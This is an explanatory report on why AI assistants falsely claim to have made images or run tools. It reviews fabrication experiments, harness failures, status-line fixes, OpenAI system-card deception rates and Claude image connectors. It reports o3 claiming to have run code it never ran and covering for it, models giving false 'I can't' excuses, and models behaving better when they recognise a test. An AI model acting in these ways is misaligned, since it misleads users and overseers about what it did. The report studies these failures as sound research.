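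### Lie, mistake or imitation

When a model with no image tool says it has made a picture, it may be lying, mistaken about its own abilities, or imitating assistants that did have an image tool. These explanations can overlap, since a model could have come to be wrong about its abilities by imitating those assistants.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that no current AI system can lie, because lying requires an internal state, a motivation and a model of another mind, while AI systems only output what their design and data determine. It concludes that complaints about false statements should go to the companies that run the systems.

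The point about design and data is weak, because human statements also have causes and can still be lies. Language models also have internal states, namely the numbers they compute while processing text, but it is much less clear whether any of those states work like beliefs or motives. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer, since the company decides which tools to connect and what to tell its users.

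*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) studies models that claim abilities they do not have. It uses invented dialogues and treats false claims as a property of the models' outputs, without addressing intent or claiming to show any effect on users. This approach is enough to count false claims, but explaining them requires other evidence.

If a model has falsely claimed to have drawn a cat, a useful experiment would be to ask a fresh copy, with the same instructions, whether it can make pictures. If the copy consistently answers yes, the original claim was probably a mistake. If it answers no, the correct information was available to the model, so a simple mistake is less likely. GPT-4's good judgement on the Infeasible Benchmark makes the second result plausible. Even then, the claim might not be a lie, because the model may not have used that information when it replied.

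Changing the situation should also help distinguish imitation from lying. If the model is imitating other assistants, the claim should depend mainly on how familiar the request sounds, and should appear whether or not the user can check it. If the model is lying, it has more reason to make the claim when the user can't check, such as when the user asks it to save the picture in a folder to open tomorrow. Lying would also be more likely if the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no image tool and then planned to hide this from the user.

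The existing experiments are more consistent with a learned habit than with a lie. When Yin and colleagues told one model not to use any tool they had not explicitly provided, its failure rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%, so the lack of an instruction did not seem to be the only cause. Changing the model's training examples had a much larger effect.

The researchers also examined the internal states of a model they had trained on mathematics. In its later layers, a simple classifier could distinguish correct replies from invented ones with about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the model processes the two kinds of reply somewhat differently, but not that it represents the invented ones as false. Neither experiment was designed to detect intent, and both used a small model, so they don't rule out lying by more capable models.

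### What developers ask of their models

Developers can require honest replies without settling whether a model can lie. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks models to be forthright, which rules out invented image links and false claims of completion, and arguably unexplained descriptions too. OpenAI also says customisation should never override any principle in the document that ranks above a guideline. It encourages but does not require outside developers to follow the same principles, so users of other companies' apps may have less protection.

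OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rules partly as a target and does not claim that its models already follow them perfectly. When ChatGPT falsely says it has completed a task, it has missed that target, and this does not mean that OpenAI approves of the behaviour.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with written principles that it calls a constitution. According to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how closely models follow their developers' rules, Anthropic said it had trained the Claude 4 models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". An earlier definition by Askell and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues adopted, specifies that an AI should be honest about its capabilities. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that generally puts ethics before helpfulness when the two conflict. If honesty counts as part of ethics, Claude without an image tool should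 admit that it can't draw a cat, even if a false claim would briefly please the user.

General principles like these leave the model to work out what is true. The designers of ClayFlect, an app that combines a chat assistant with generated sample images, gave their model a more precise rule. *I'm Very Happy for It to Start Hallucinating a Little Bit* (2026) records that the model can't mention making a new image unless it has turned on the setting auto_generate_reference_image in the same reply. Even then, it must say that it is generating the image now, because the image appears only later. If it is not generating an image, it must not describe one as if it existed.

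A program can help enforce this rule by holding back any reply in which the model announces a picture while the setting is off. The careful wording also allows the model's statement to be true when written, even if the image generator then fails.

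## Experiments on tools that fail or are never run

ClayFlect's rule prevents its model from announcing a picture it never requested. The rule doesn't help if the harness drops the request or the tool returns nothing usable. Researchers have tested what language models tell users in both situations, but mostly with tools that look up data, such as the weather or a bank balance, rather than with image generators.

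A false report about a data tool is harder to spot than one about an image generator. If a model has no weather data and makes up a temperature, the user can't tell it from a real one, but someone using a chat assistant can usually see that a promised picture is missing.

### Answers written before the tool runs

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents (language models that work through a task by calling tools in a loop) on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping services. Gurram counted a fabrication when an agent reported a result or a completed action even though no tool had returned anything. Agents did this in 0% to 42.5% of attempts, depending on the model.

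Much of the problem came from the harness. To call a tool, a model wrote a line beginning "Action:", and to finish the task it wrote one beginning "Final Answer:". If a user asked about the weather in Mumbai, for example, a model might write a call to the weather tool and then, without waiting for the result, a final answer giving the temperature as 31 degrees. The harness gave priority to final answers, so it ended the task and never ran the call. In 469 attempts by the commercial models, the harness ran no calls, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and a final answer together.

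The same model can call tools much more often with a different harness. Qwen2.5-14B called them in 61% of attempts here, but in 93.5% with native function calling, where a model uses a call format from its training and the harness receives the calls separately from the prose. Gurram's other suggested remedies are to make the model stop after it writes an action, or to reject any final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run.

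The harness does not explain everything, because models also differed in what they wrote when no call ran. We can separate the two parts:

fabrication rate = share of attempts with no call × share of those attempts that report a result anyway.

The table shows this for six of the models. Its rates are based on a language model's judgements and are higher than the 0% to 42.5% above, which came from a fixed rule. That rule rarely flagged an honest answer but missed about a third of the fabrications that the language model found.

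| Model | Attempts with no call | Of these, reported a result anyway | Overall fabrication rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | – | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 67% | 26% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 63% | 77% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 69% | 65.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini made up results at almost the same overall rate, but for different reasons. GPT-4.1-mini usually called the tool, but nearly always made up a result when it didn't. GPT-4o-mini often failed to call the tool, but then usually gave a placeholder, a refusal or some other response that wasn't a false result. If Qwen2.5-14B still made up a result in 67% of the cases where it didn't call the tool, switching to native function calling would lower its overall rate from 26% to about 4% without making the model more honest.

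Simulating the tools probably did not cause the fabrication. In a smaller trial, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a calculator. They fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated attempts and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tool does, so it could affect an image generator too. A model might write a call for a picture of a cat and an otter, followed by "Here's your picture", and the harness would deliver only the sentence. Writing the sentence before the call runs matters less for pictures, though, because "Here's your picture" becomes true if the harness then runs the call and displays the result underneath. A weather report written that early could be right only by luck. An image harness could therefore run the call and hold back the text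 until a picture exists, but any description of the picture in that text would still be a guess.

### Scores that miss a fabrication

Gurram also found that a common way of scoring agents can hide fabrications. On ordinary tasks, a simple rule that looked for words from a reference answer passed 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. A stricter program, which checked which calls ran and what values they returned, passed only 5.6% of the same answers. The simple rule accepted made-up forecasts because they named the right city.

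The first two versions of the study used this kind of weaker scoring. After changing the scoring, Gurram withdrew several claims, including the claim that a simple monitoring program reduced false answers in every model that called tools. The apparent benefit came mostly from how often the monitor withheld answers, right or wrong.

A grader that reads only an assistant's words would make the same mistake with pictures, because "Here is a gray tabby hugging an otter" matches the request even if no image was generated. Counting the image files would show that the picture is missing.

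### A call that runs with the wrong contents

In another experiment, Gurram let the calls run. After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The model then received the weather for Manchester and could detect the change only from the result.

Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without the change, giving 1,085 pairs of attempts. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% with the change. The effect was larger when the altered call ran without an error. Of the tasks where this happened, models had solved 277 without the change, and the change made them fail 186 of those (67%). It was rare for a model to notice the problem and repeat the call with the right value.

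This resembles an image service rewriting a prompt after the language model sends it. If the service changes the otter to a dog and returns only "ok", the language model has even less chance of noticing than it had with the weather. A model that receives the picture could do better, since a dog is easy to tell from an otter, but only if it looks at the picture. In TOBench, models often stopped without a proper visual check.

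### Failures with and without an error message

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the last step on its own, when the model reports to the user. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned anything usable, even on retries. Each of the 1,024 test items required an exact value from a fictional organisation's records, such as a bank balance, so the model could not know the answer from its training.

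The items cover 16 subjects and eight types of failure. Two types are signalled, meaning the tool's result has the status "error", and the other six are unsignalled. The main results use 688 items, 86 for each type. The researchers analysed the rest separately because those questions fell outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model could truthfully say it had no access to the information.

The table shows how often the model replied dishonestly, by the researchers' definition, when instructed to base its answers on the value from the tool. The last column suggests a similar failure for an image generator.

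| Failure | Status | Dishonest replies | A similar image failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server error | error | 0% | The image service reports a fault |
| Timeout | error | 0% | The service reports that rendering took too long |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% | A blank rectangle replaces a blocked picture |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% | The image file won't open |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% | The tool returns an earlier picture again |
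| Missing field | ok | 14.0% | The result contains a caption but no image |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% | The image file is empty |
| Cut-off result | ok | 3.5% | Only the top of the picture arrives |

None of the 172 replies to signalled failures was dishonest, compared with 97 of the 516 replies to unsignalled ones, or 18.8%. The overall rate of 14.10% therefore depends on the mix of failures in the test:

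overall rate = share of failures that are unsignalled × 18.8%.

In the test, that share was three quarters. If a real service signalled nine out of ten failures, and the rest resembled those in the test, the same model would reply dishonestly after only about 1.9% of the service's failures.

The 45.3% for redacted values needs careful interpretation because Sethi and colleagues count a reply as a fabrication whether it invents a value or repeats the unusable content as though it were the answer. "Your balance is [REDACTED]" is a poor reply, but it would mislead fewer people than an invented sum. Similarly, if a model presented a blank rectangle as the finished picture, the failure would be obvious to anyone who looked at it.

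The rate also depended on the instructions. It fell to 10.17% without the sentence about relying on the tool. With the standard instructions from CrewAI, a framework for building agents, it was 24.67%, although that test used a slightly different procedure. None of the nine such frameworks the researchers examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed.

The evidence has some limits. Most of the results come from one model, and a related Gemini model judged the replies. The researchers checked the judge against human labels on only 30 replies. But three other models showed the same general pattern in a smaller set of tests, and the smaller models fabricated more often.

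### Four replies to an empty image file

Sethi and colleagues sorted the replies into four kinds: honest reports, unfaithful refusals, hedged replies and fabrications. In an unfaithful refusal, the model withholds the value and blames a rule or limitation that doesn't exist.

The same labels can describe a failed request for a picture. Suppose a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The tool returns "ok" and a zero-byte file, and the harness passes the status and the file size to the language model.

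| Kind of reply | Example | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest report | "The image tool reported success, but the file it returned is empty, so I don't have a picture to show you." | Nothing |
| False excuse | "I'm not able to create images." | The model has an image tool, and the tool failed for another reason |
| Hedged reply | "Here's your cat hugging an otter, though the file may not open properly." | It presents an empty file as a picture that might have a fault |
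| Fabrication | "Here's your cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf!" | There is no picture |

Sethi and colleagues combine false excuses and fabrications in one measure:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + false excuses) / all attempts with a failed tool.

This rate excludes hedged replies, but that barely changes it, because the researchers found only one hedged reply among 5,111. When the model passed on a bad value, it almost never added a warning.

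False excuses were also uncommon. They made up 12 of the 70 dishonest replies without the instruction to rely on the tool, and 1 of the 97 with it. They may be more common with image generators, because the conversations that developers use for training often include "I can't create images" and probably include "I can't look up account balances" much less often.

Fabrications may also be more common with pictures. In the data test, an empty result led to a dishonest reply only 8.1% of the time, perhaps because the model had no value to put in its answer. A model can announce a picture without getting anything from the tool, because it can take every detail, including the orange scarf, from the user's request.

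This example also assumes that the harness gives the language model the size of the file. Suppose instead that the model receives only "ok" and a link, and that for one "ok" in a hundred the file is empty. A model that always announces a picture will be right 99 times out of 100, and training it to be honest would not help it identify the exception. It could instead say "The tool reports that the picture is ready, so tell me if you can't see it", which would be true in all 100 cases.

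### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced the dishonest replies by adding a short instruction. It told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Its examples of failure included an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text.

The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 of the 688 replies to six. Ninety-two items improved and one got worse. The instruction also worked when the researchers added it to the standard instructions of three agent frameworks, though less completely. CrewAI's rate, for example, fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight subjects the researchers had set aside for this test.

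The researchers also tried telling the model to verify the result without giving it a named way to report failure. The rate fell to 6.54% when they added this to the original instruction, and to 4.51% when they replaced the original instruction with it. They conclude that the model mainly needed an explicit alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the status instruction also listed most of the failure types in the test, so some of the improvement may have come from telling the model what to look for.

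Every tool in the test failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The results therefore do not show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result. With an image generator, a model that made this mistake would tell the user that the request had failed even though the harness held a finished picture.

Ordinary software can also read the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its reply was honest more than 99% of the time. Almost half of the replies without a status line were fabrications, so a harness could hold back any reply without one and ask the model to try again.

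An image assistant could use a similar line, but only if the language model receives the picture or some facts about the file. Otherwise it would write OK whenever the tool reported OK. The harness can do many of these checks more reliably. A short program can test whether the file is empty, opens as an image or is identical to the previous picture. If a check fails, the harness can change the status to "error" before the language model receives it. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of conversion for tools in general, and their results for signalled failures suggest it would work well. These checks would not catch a complete, valid picture that doesn't match the request, such as one with a green scarf when the user asked for another colour.

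### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Transluce tested the model without a tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code.

In one conversation, o3 said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number and claimed to have checked that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake and did not mention that it had never run the check.

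According to OpenAI, the released version of o3 used tools as part of its reasoning and could, among other things, run Python and generate images. Transluce suggested that training with tools might have taught the model to act as if it had them when it didn't. If so, a model trained to call an image generator might falsely claim to have made a picture when a developer uses it without one, though Transluce did not test this.

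Transluce also pointed out that o3 did not keep its reasoning from one message to the next. When a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, the model may have had no record of its reasoning and made up a plausible account instead. Something similar could explain why Gemini described mushrooms after generating a picture of a goose.

### Broken tools and missing images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or about having finished a task. To reduce this in gpt-5-thinking, o3's successor and the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool or made it return error codes. In others, it removed something the model needed, such as the image a question was about.

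OpenAI then measured how often the two models gave deceptive answers in similar situations.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts with the images removed | 87% | 9% |

A slide in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch video gave a different figure for programming from the 17% in the system card. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the slide showed 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as high. The 50% label was probably wrong, since 47.4 is about 2.8 times 17, which roughly matches the bars.

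The 87% figure shows that o3 would readily describe an image it had never received, but it doesn't measure how often o3 would claim to have made one.

The browsing result seems to conflict with the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for signalled failures, because a disabled tool or an error code is also a clear sign of failure. One likely reason is that a model can often answer a research question from memory, but can't know the balance of a fictional account. OpenAI had also chosen situations in which its earlier models did especially badly. A picture is more like the account balance, since the model can't supply it from memory, but given the o3 result, an error message may not always be enough.

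The large improvements may partly reflect training on very similar tasks. On AbstentionBench, a more general test of unanswerable questions, o3 correctly declined to answer 44% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 53%, a much smaller gain.

OpenAI also looked at conversations representative of ordinary use. A program that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. On test data, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. If those figures also held in ordinary use, the true rate would be

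flagged rate × 0.81 / 0.84,

or about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The program's mistakes in the two directions almost cancel out. These rates cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for images.

### Tests of the GPT-6 models

OpenAI again measured the deceptive behaviours from the GPT-5 report in GPT-5.4 Thinking, using prompts representative of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the text-output model that now calls the company's image generators, includes two relevant tests.

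One test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

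The other test uses programming tasks chosen to elicit misleading statements. These include false reports of completed actions, available tools and "ongoing background work". ChatGPT made the last kind of claim while the kiosk buyer waited for a picture. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and in the updated version nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

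OpenAI ran both tests without its usual instructions against such behaviour, so its own products may do better. The ratios show clear progress between versions but don't measure how often a user would encounter the problem. Neither test involves an image generator, and an unavailable search tool is a different problem from a tool that returns "ok" with an empty file.

The models may also behave better because they recognise a test. When GPT-6 Astra repeated past programming work by OpenAI staff, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only cases where neither model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests of deception and sabotage, the evaluation group Apollo Research found such awareness in 41% to 51% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, depending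 on the reasoning setting. It concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence of good alignment.

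## Claude: a connected image generator, or drawing by code

Anthropic's Claude models don't come with an image generator, whereas OpenAI and xAI supply one alongside their language models. Anyone who wants Claude to call a generator has to connect one. Claude can also draw without one, by writing code that other software turns into a picture.

### What Claude can produce

According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all current Claude models accept text and images and produce text. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, calls Claude "an image understanding model only" and says it cannot create or edit images.

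Anthropic writes in *Can Claude produce images?* that Claude doesn't generate photos or illustrations the way image generators do, but can build diagrams, charts and interactive visuals inside a conversation. Claude writes these in HTML, the language of web pages, and SVG, a text format for describing shapes. The feature is in beta in the web and desktop apps.

Both answers are accurate, because the developer guide describes what the model outputs and the help page describes what the user sees after other software processes that output. But a model that learned only the guide's answer might refuse to draw a cat it could have drawn in SVG. If it learned only the help page's answer, it might not warn the user that the cat will look nothing like a photo.

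Anthropic has also built a design tool on this ability. As described in *Claude Design*, it drafts a visual that the user can edit and export as a PDF, PowerPoint file or web page. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) announced in October that the tool was available on every plan, including the free one. Claude can also operate other companies' design software. MacRumors' *Claude Gains Integrations With Adobe, Blender, SketchUp and Other Creative Apps* (2026) lists connections to Photoshop and the 3D program Blender, among others.

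### Connecting a generator

Claude needs an outside image generator to make a photo of a cat hugging an otter. It can reach one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A company that wants to offer tools runs a program called an MCP server. The server gives Claude's app (the harness) a list of its tools, with each tool's description and arguments. The app passes Claude's tool calls to the server in a standard form, so the app's developers don't have to write a new connection for every tool.

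Users can add a server by entering its address, which creates what Anthropic calls a custom connector. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that the connection comes from Anthropic's computers, even if the user has the desktop app. Someone who runs an image generator at home therefore can't connect it this way unless it is reachable from the internet. The desktop app has a separate mechanism for local servers.

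In August 2025, Hugging Face (2025) published instructions for giving Claude an image generator. Hugging Face hosts small apps called Spaces, and its MCP server can make a Space available to Claude as a tool. The user opened a free account, connected Claude and chose which generators to add. Hugging Face recommended FLUX.1 Krea for realistic photos and Qwen-Image for posters and signs with legible text.

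The suggested first request was "Use Krea to create an image of a vibrant garden with victorian house". It names the tool and asks for an image, so Claude should have little trouble deciding whether to call it. Users could also keep both generators on and ask each for the same scene.

Qwen-Image came with an optional prompt enhancer, which the user had to select from a menu before sending the request to Claude. This made its rewriting much easier to notice than ChatGPT's. Claude could still change the wording when it wrote the tool call. Hugging Face presented this as an advantage because longer prompts may produce better pictures.

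### How the connection broke

Around October 2025 the instructions stopped working. A user commented below them that the image tools were gone and only one tool was left. According to its description, that tool would return a link to a Space that the user could open but that "may not be visible to the Assistant". The instructions' author replied that Anthropic had changed its policy and switched off image generation for connectors from its official directory. Adding the same server manually as a custom connector brought the tools back.

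An earlier version of Anthropic's directory policy barred MCP servers that could generate images, video or audio, except for design tools that produced things like diagrams and logos, as long as the results were not "human-like". Anthropic has since widened the exception. A design tool may now generate images as part of its work if its developer doesn't offer standalone image generation as a primary service. A plain image generator still needs Anthropic's written permission.

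Another user reported that "gradio access is disabled" in the session. A different user got a picture only after adding the server with a longer address that named the FLUX.1 Krea Space, giving the image tools permission to write and delete, and paying for a Claude subscription. Anthropic once restricted custom connectors to paid plans, but free users can now have one.

The permission to write and delete, which seems strange for an image tool, may come from the way developers label their tools. Anthropic asks them to mark each tool in its directory as either read-only or capable of changing or deleting data. Claude's app can run a read-only tool without asking the user, but always asks before running the other kind. If an image tool isn't marked read-only, the user has to approve it, and gets no picture if they miss or decline the request.

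None of these problems required any change in Claude, but each one changed the honest answer to a request for a photo.

| What has happened | What Claude can truthfully tell the user |
| --- | --- |
| The chat has no connector for images | It can't make a photo here, but the user could connect a generator |
| The connector works, but its image tools are off | It can reach Hugging Face, but not an image generator |
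| The user hasn't approved the tool | The request needs the user's permission |
| The only tool returns a link to a Space | The user can open the generator, but Claude may not see what it makes |

"I can't create images" would be a poor answer in all four cases. It is nearly true in the first, but the user still wouldn't learn that connecting a generator could help.

Anthropic's directory policy requires tools to have accurate descriptions and to return helpful error messages instead of a bare "Internal Server Error". These messages give Claude accurate information to pass on when a request fails. But most people would add a standalone image generator through a custom connector, which doesn't have to meet those requirements.

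### Can Claude see the picture?

Hugging Face wrote that the assistant can "see" the pictures it requests and then help improve them "to get perfect results". The first half of that claim is plausible, because Claude can read images and a tool call can return one. But Claude needs to receive the picture itself, and the tool that returned only a link might not have provided it. Hugging Face also has a setting called "Remove Embedded Images", which strips pictures out of the results for apps that handle images badly. With that setting on, Claude would be describing a picture based on its own prompt.

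Looking at a picture is cheap. Claude divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and processes each one as a visual token, so the cost is

visual tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens, which costs about half a cent with Claude Opus 5.5. Generating the picture may well cost more. Ball, in *AI Image Generation*, a guide based on his own experiments, puts the price at anything from a fraction of a cent to 15 cents or more.

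The claim of "perfect results" is harder to accept, because Claude's ability to check images is limited. Anthropic warns that Claude's judgements of position are approximate, as are its counts, especially when a picture has many small objects. The current models also shrink any image with a side longer than 2,576 pixels, which can make small lettering unreadable. Claude refuses to name people in pictures, so it would be a poor judge of whether a portrait looks like the person the user asked for. Image generators have also often got counting, position and lettering wrong, so Claude's vision may be weakest where a check would help most.

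### Generate, check, rewrite, try again

A language model that can see its results can work in a loop. Suppose the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. Claude sends a prompt to the generator and checks the picture against each part of the request. If the scarf is around the cat's neck, Claude rewrites the prompt to make it clearer that the otter is wearing the scarf, then tries again. It stops when the picture matches the request or it reaches a limit on attempts. Ball found that agents are good at this process, although he thought that people still had to supply the taste.

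*Agentic Flow Steering and Parallel Rollout Search for Spatially Grounded Text-to-Image Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a more elaborate loop works. Its system, AFS-Search, pairs the image generator FLUX.1-dev with a critic, a separate model that can read images. The critic first rewrites the user's prompt and, at the end, scores the finished picture. If the score is below 7.5 out of 10, the critic revises the prompt and the process starts again, at most once or twice.

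What makes AFS-Search unusual is that the critic also looks at the picture before it is finished. FLUX.1-dev starts from random noise and gradually removes it. At time t, which runs from 1 down to 0, the unfinished picture is approximately a mixture:

unfinished picture = t × noise + (1 − t) × finished picture.

At each step the generator predicts a direction of travel, v, which is roughly the noise minus the finished picture. The system can rearrange this to get a preview:

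finished picture ≈ unfinished picture − t × v.

About 40% of the way through, the critic examines such a preview for faults. The system then tries three continuations. It carries on as before, adds some random noise to reach a different layout, or corrects the fault directly. For the correction, the system marks the faulty region and adjusts v there to reduce

similarity(preview, fault) − similarity(preview, target),

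where CLIP, the model from the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, measures the similarity. With the otter, the fault might be "a green scarf" and the target "an orange scarf". The system runs each continuation for a few steps, and the critic picks the best.

The table gives results on T2I-CompBench, an automatic test of whether pictures show the right colours, shapes, textures and relationships. The faster version uses a smaller critic.

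| System | Average score | Score for positions | Time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev alone | 0.477 | 0.275 | 11.7 seconds |
| AFS-Search-Fast | 0.622 | 0.542 | 32.5 seconds |
| AFS-Search-Pro | 0.675 | 0.625 | 62.3 seconds |

The better version took more than five times as long as the generator alone. The faster version gave 73% of the improvement in about 41% of the extra time, so it would suit most people waiting in a chat window.

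Claude could copy only part of this. It can rewrite a prompt and start again, but a connected generator like FLUX.1 Krea returns a finished picture, with no preview and no way to adjust the drawing halfway through. Chen and colleagues did not test rewriting and restarting without the other parts. Removing the restarts lowered the average from 0.675 to 0.546, and removing the prompt rewriting lowered it to 0.548. Each removal erased about 65% of the total gain. The parts clearly depend on one another, so we can't estimate Claude's gain by adding up their separate contributions.

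Chen and colleagues argue that starting again often can't fix a small detail without changing the rest of the picture. ChatGPT's pelican, for example, gained a top hat when the user had asked only for bow ties. A loop that fixes the scarf might therefore lose the otter's expression, which the user had liked.

### When the check is wrong

The quality of its checks limits how well a loop works. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that read images can spot image generators' mistakes. They defined 27 kinds of failure, such as wrong counts, misplaced objects, garbled text and distorted hands, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each one. Five open generators made a picture for every prompt, and people marked whether each picture contained the failure.

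The best generator, Flux, avoided the failure in 51% of its pictures, and the worst, Stable Diffusion XL, in 21%. Flux put the right colours on the right objects 93% of the time, but no generator produced an acceptable picture in the main counting test or the long-text test.

The three image-reading models judged the pictures correctly between 74% and 77% of the time. The full FineGRAIN system agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an existing automatic score. FineGRAIN came close to human performance on counting and long text, but people had marked every picture in those categories as a failure, so a checker that always answered "wrong" would have matched them. The models often overlooked distorted bodies and sometimes attributed them to optical illusions.

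We can estimate what a checker like this would do in a loop. Let p be the chance that a picture is right, a the chance that the checker accepts a right picture, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the loop runs until the checker accepts something, then

share of accepted pictures that are right = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

Suppose the checker is right 75% of the time for good and bad pictures alike, so a is 0.75 and b is 0.25. With Flux, 76% of the accepted pictures would be correct, up from 51% with no check. With Stable Diffusion XL, the share would rise from 21% to 44%, so if the model told users that every accepted picture was correct, it would be wrong more than half the time. Allowing more attempts wouldn't change this, because each one is also another chance to accept a bad picture.

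Unlike in the earlier cases, the model here makes a false completion claim after checking the picture. The user asks for five otters and the generator draws six, but the model looks at the picture, counts five and reports that it has drawn five otters as requested. When ChatGPT claimed the kiosk buyer's design was ready, it had no picture to check. Training the model to admit failure would do little good here, because it hasn't noticed the mistake. The user may also trust the report more if the model mentions that it checked.

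The wording of the check also matters. Hayes and colleagues found that for some kinds of failure, models did worse when they could see the original prompt, because they became more likely to say the image matched it. FineGRAIN therefore uses questions such as "How many otters are there?" and has another language model compare the answer with the request. This would be difficult for Claude in an ordinary chat, because the conversation already contains the request and usually the image prompt Claude wrote. A developer could avoid the problem by sending only the picture and a few neutral questions to a new instance of Claude.

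A loop limited to three attempts may also end without a picture that passes the check. If the harness delivers the last picture anyway and the model announces success as usual, that claim is false even though the check correctly detected the failure. The model should say which requirement the picture still misses.

These error rates are probably too high for late 2026. Hayes and colleagues tested only open models, not Claude, and Ball considers the problems with spelling and fingers mostly fixed in newer generators. But Anthropic's warnings about counting and position suggest Claude's checks still aren't reliable enough for it to promise that a picture is correct. Claude can say what it sees, such as "I count five otters", and let the user confirm it.

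### Drawing by code

Claude can avoid the image generator altogether by describing a picture in code. For instance, the "blue circle on a black background" that Gemini failed to deliver takes only a few lines of SVG:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="black"/>
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="30" fill="blue"/>
</svg>
```

This is ordinary text, so a text-output model can write it. A web browser displays it as a black square with a blue circle in the middle. If the user wants a green circle, the model changes one word and the rest of the image stays the same. A model with access to a programming environment can also write scripts that produce image files, PDFs or 3D scenes.

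Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, argues that drawing by code is now the better method for most of the pictures he needs. He asked Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style SVG poster about efforts to save the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. Gemini searched the web for facts and drew a plump green bird on a branch of red fruit, surrounded by statistics. Willison checked the statistics and found them all correct.

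The poster took several rounds. Willison was using AI Studio, which doesn't render SVG, so Gemini could not see what it had drawn. He had to ask for a more realistic face and send pictures of the places where the text didn't fit its box. Drawing by code therefore still needs a visual check, but corrections are more predictable because the model can move one piece of text without redrawing the parrot.

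Willison mainly argues that everything in such a poster remains editable. He could change the text by hand or open the file in a drawing program and move the bird. The lettering is consistent because it comes from real fonts, whereas a generator draws the shape of each letter. Pictures from a generator also have no separate layers to adjust, and can contain glitches that show up when the viewer zooms in.

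He makes an exception for photorealistic pictures, where he thinks image generators "still have their place". His preference also reflects his needs, which are mostly diagrams, posters, interfaces and game graphics, and his one detailed example is a poster. Among the requests that failed in Gemini and ChatGPT, the food festival flyer would have suited code well, but code would have been much less useful to the kiosk buyer, who wanted to see realistic changes to a photo.

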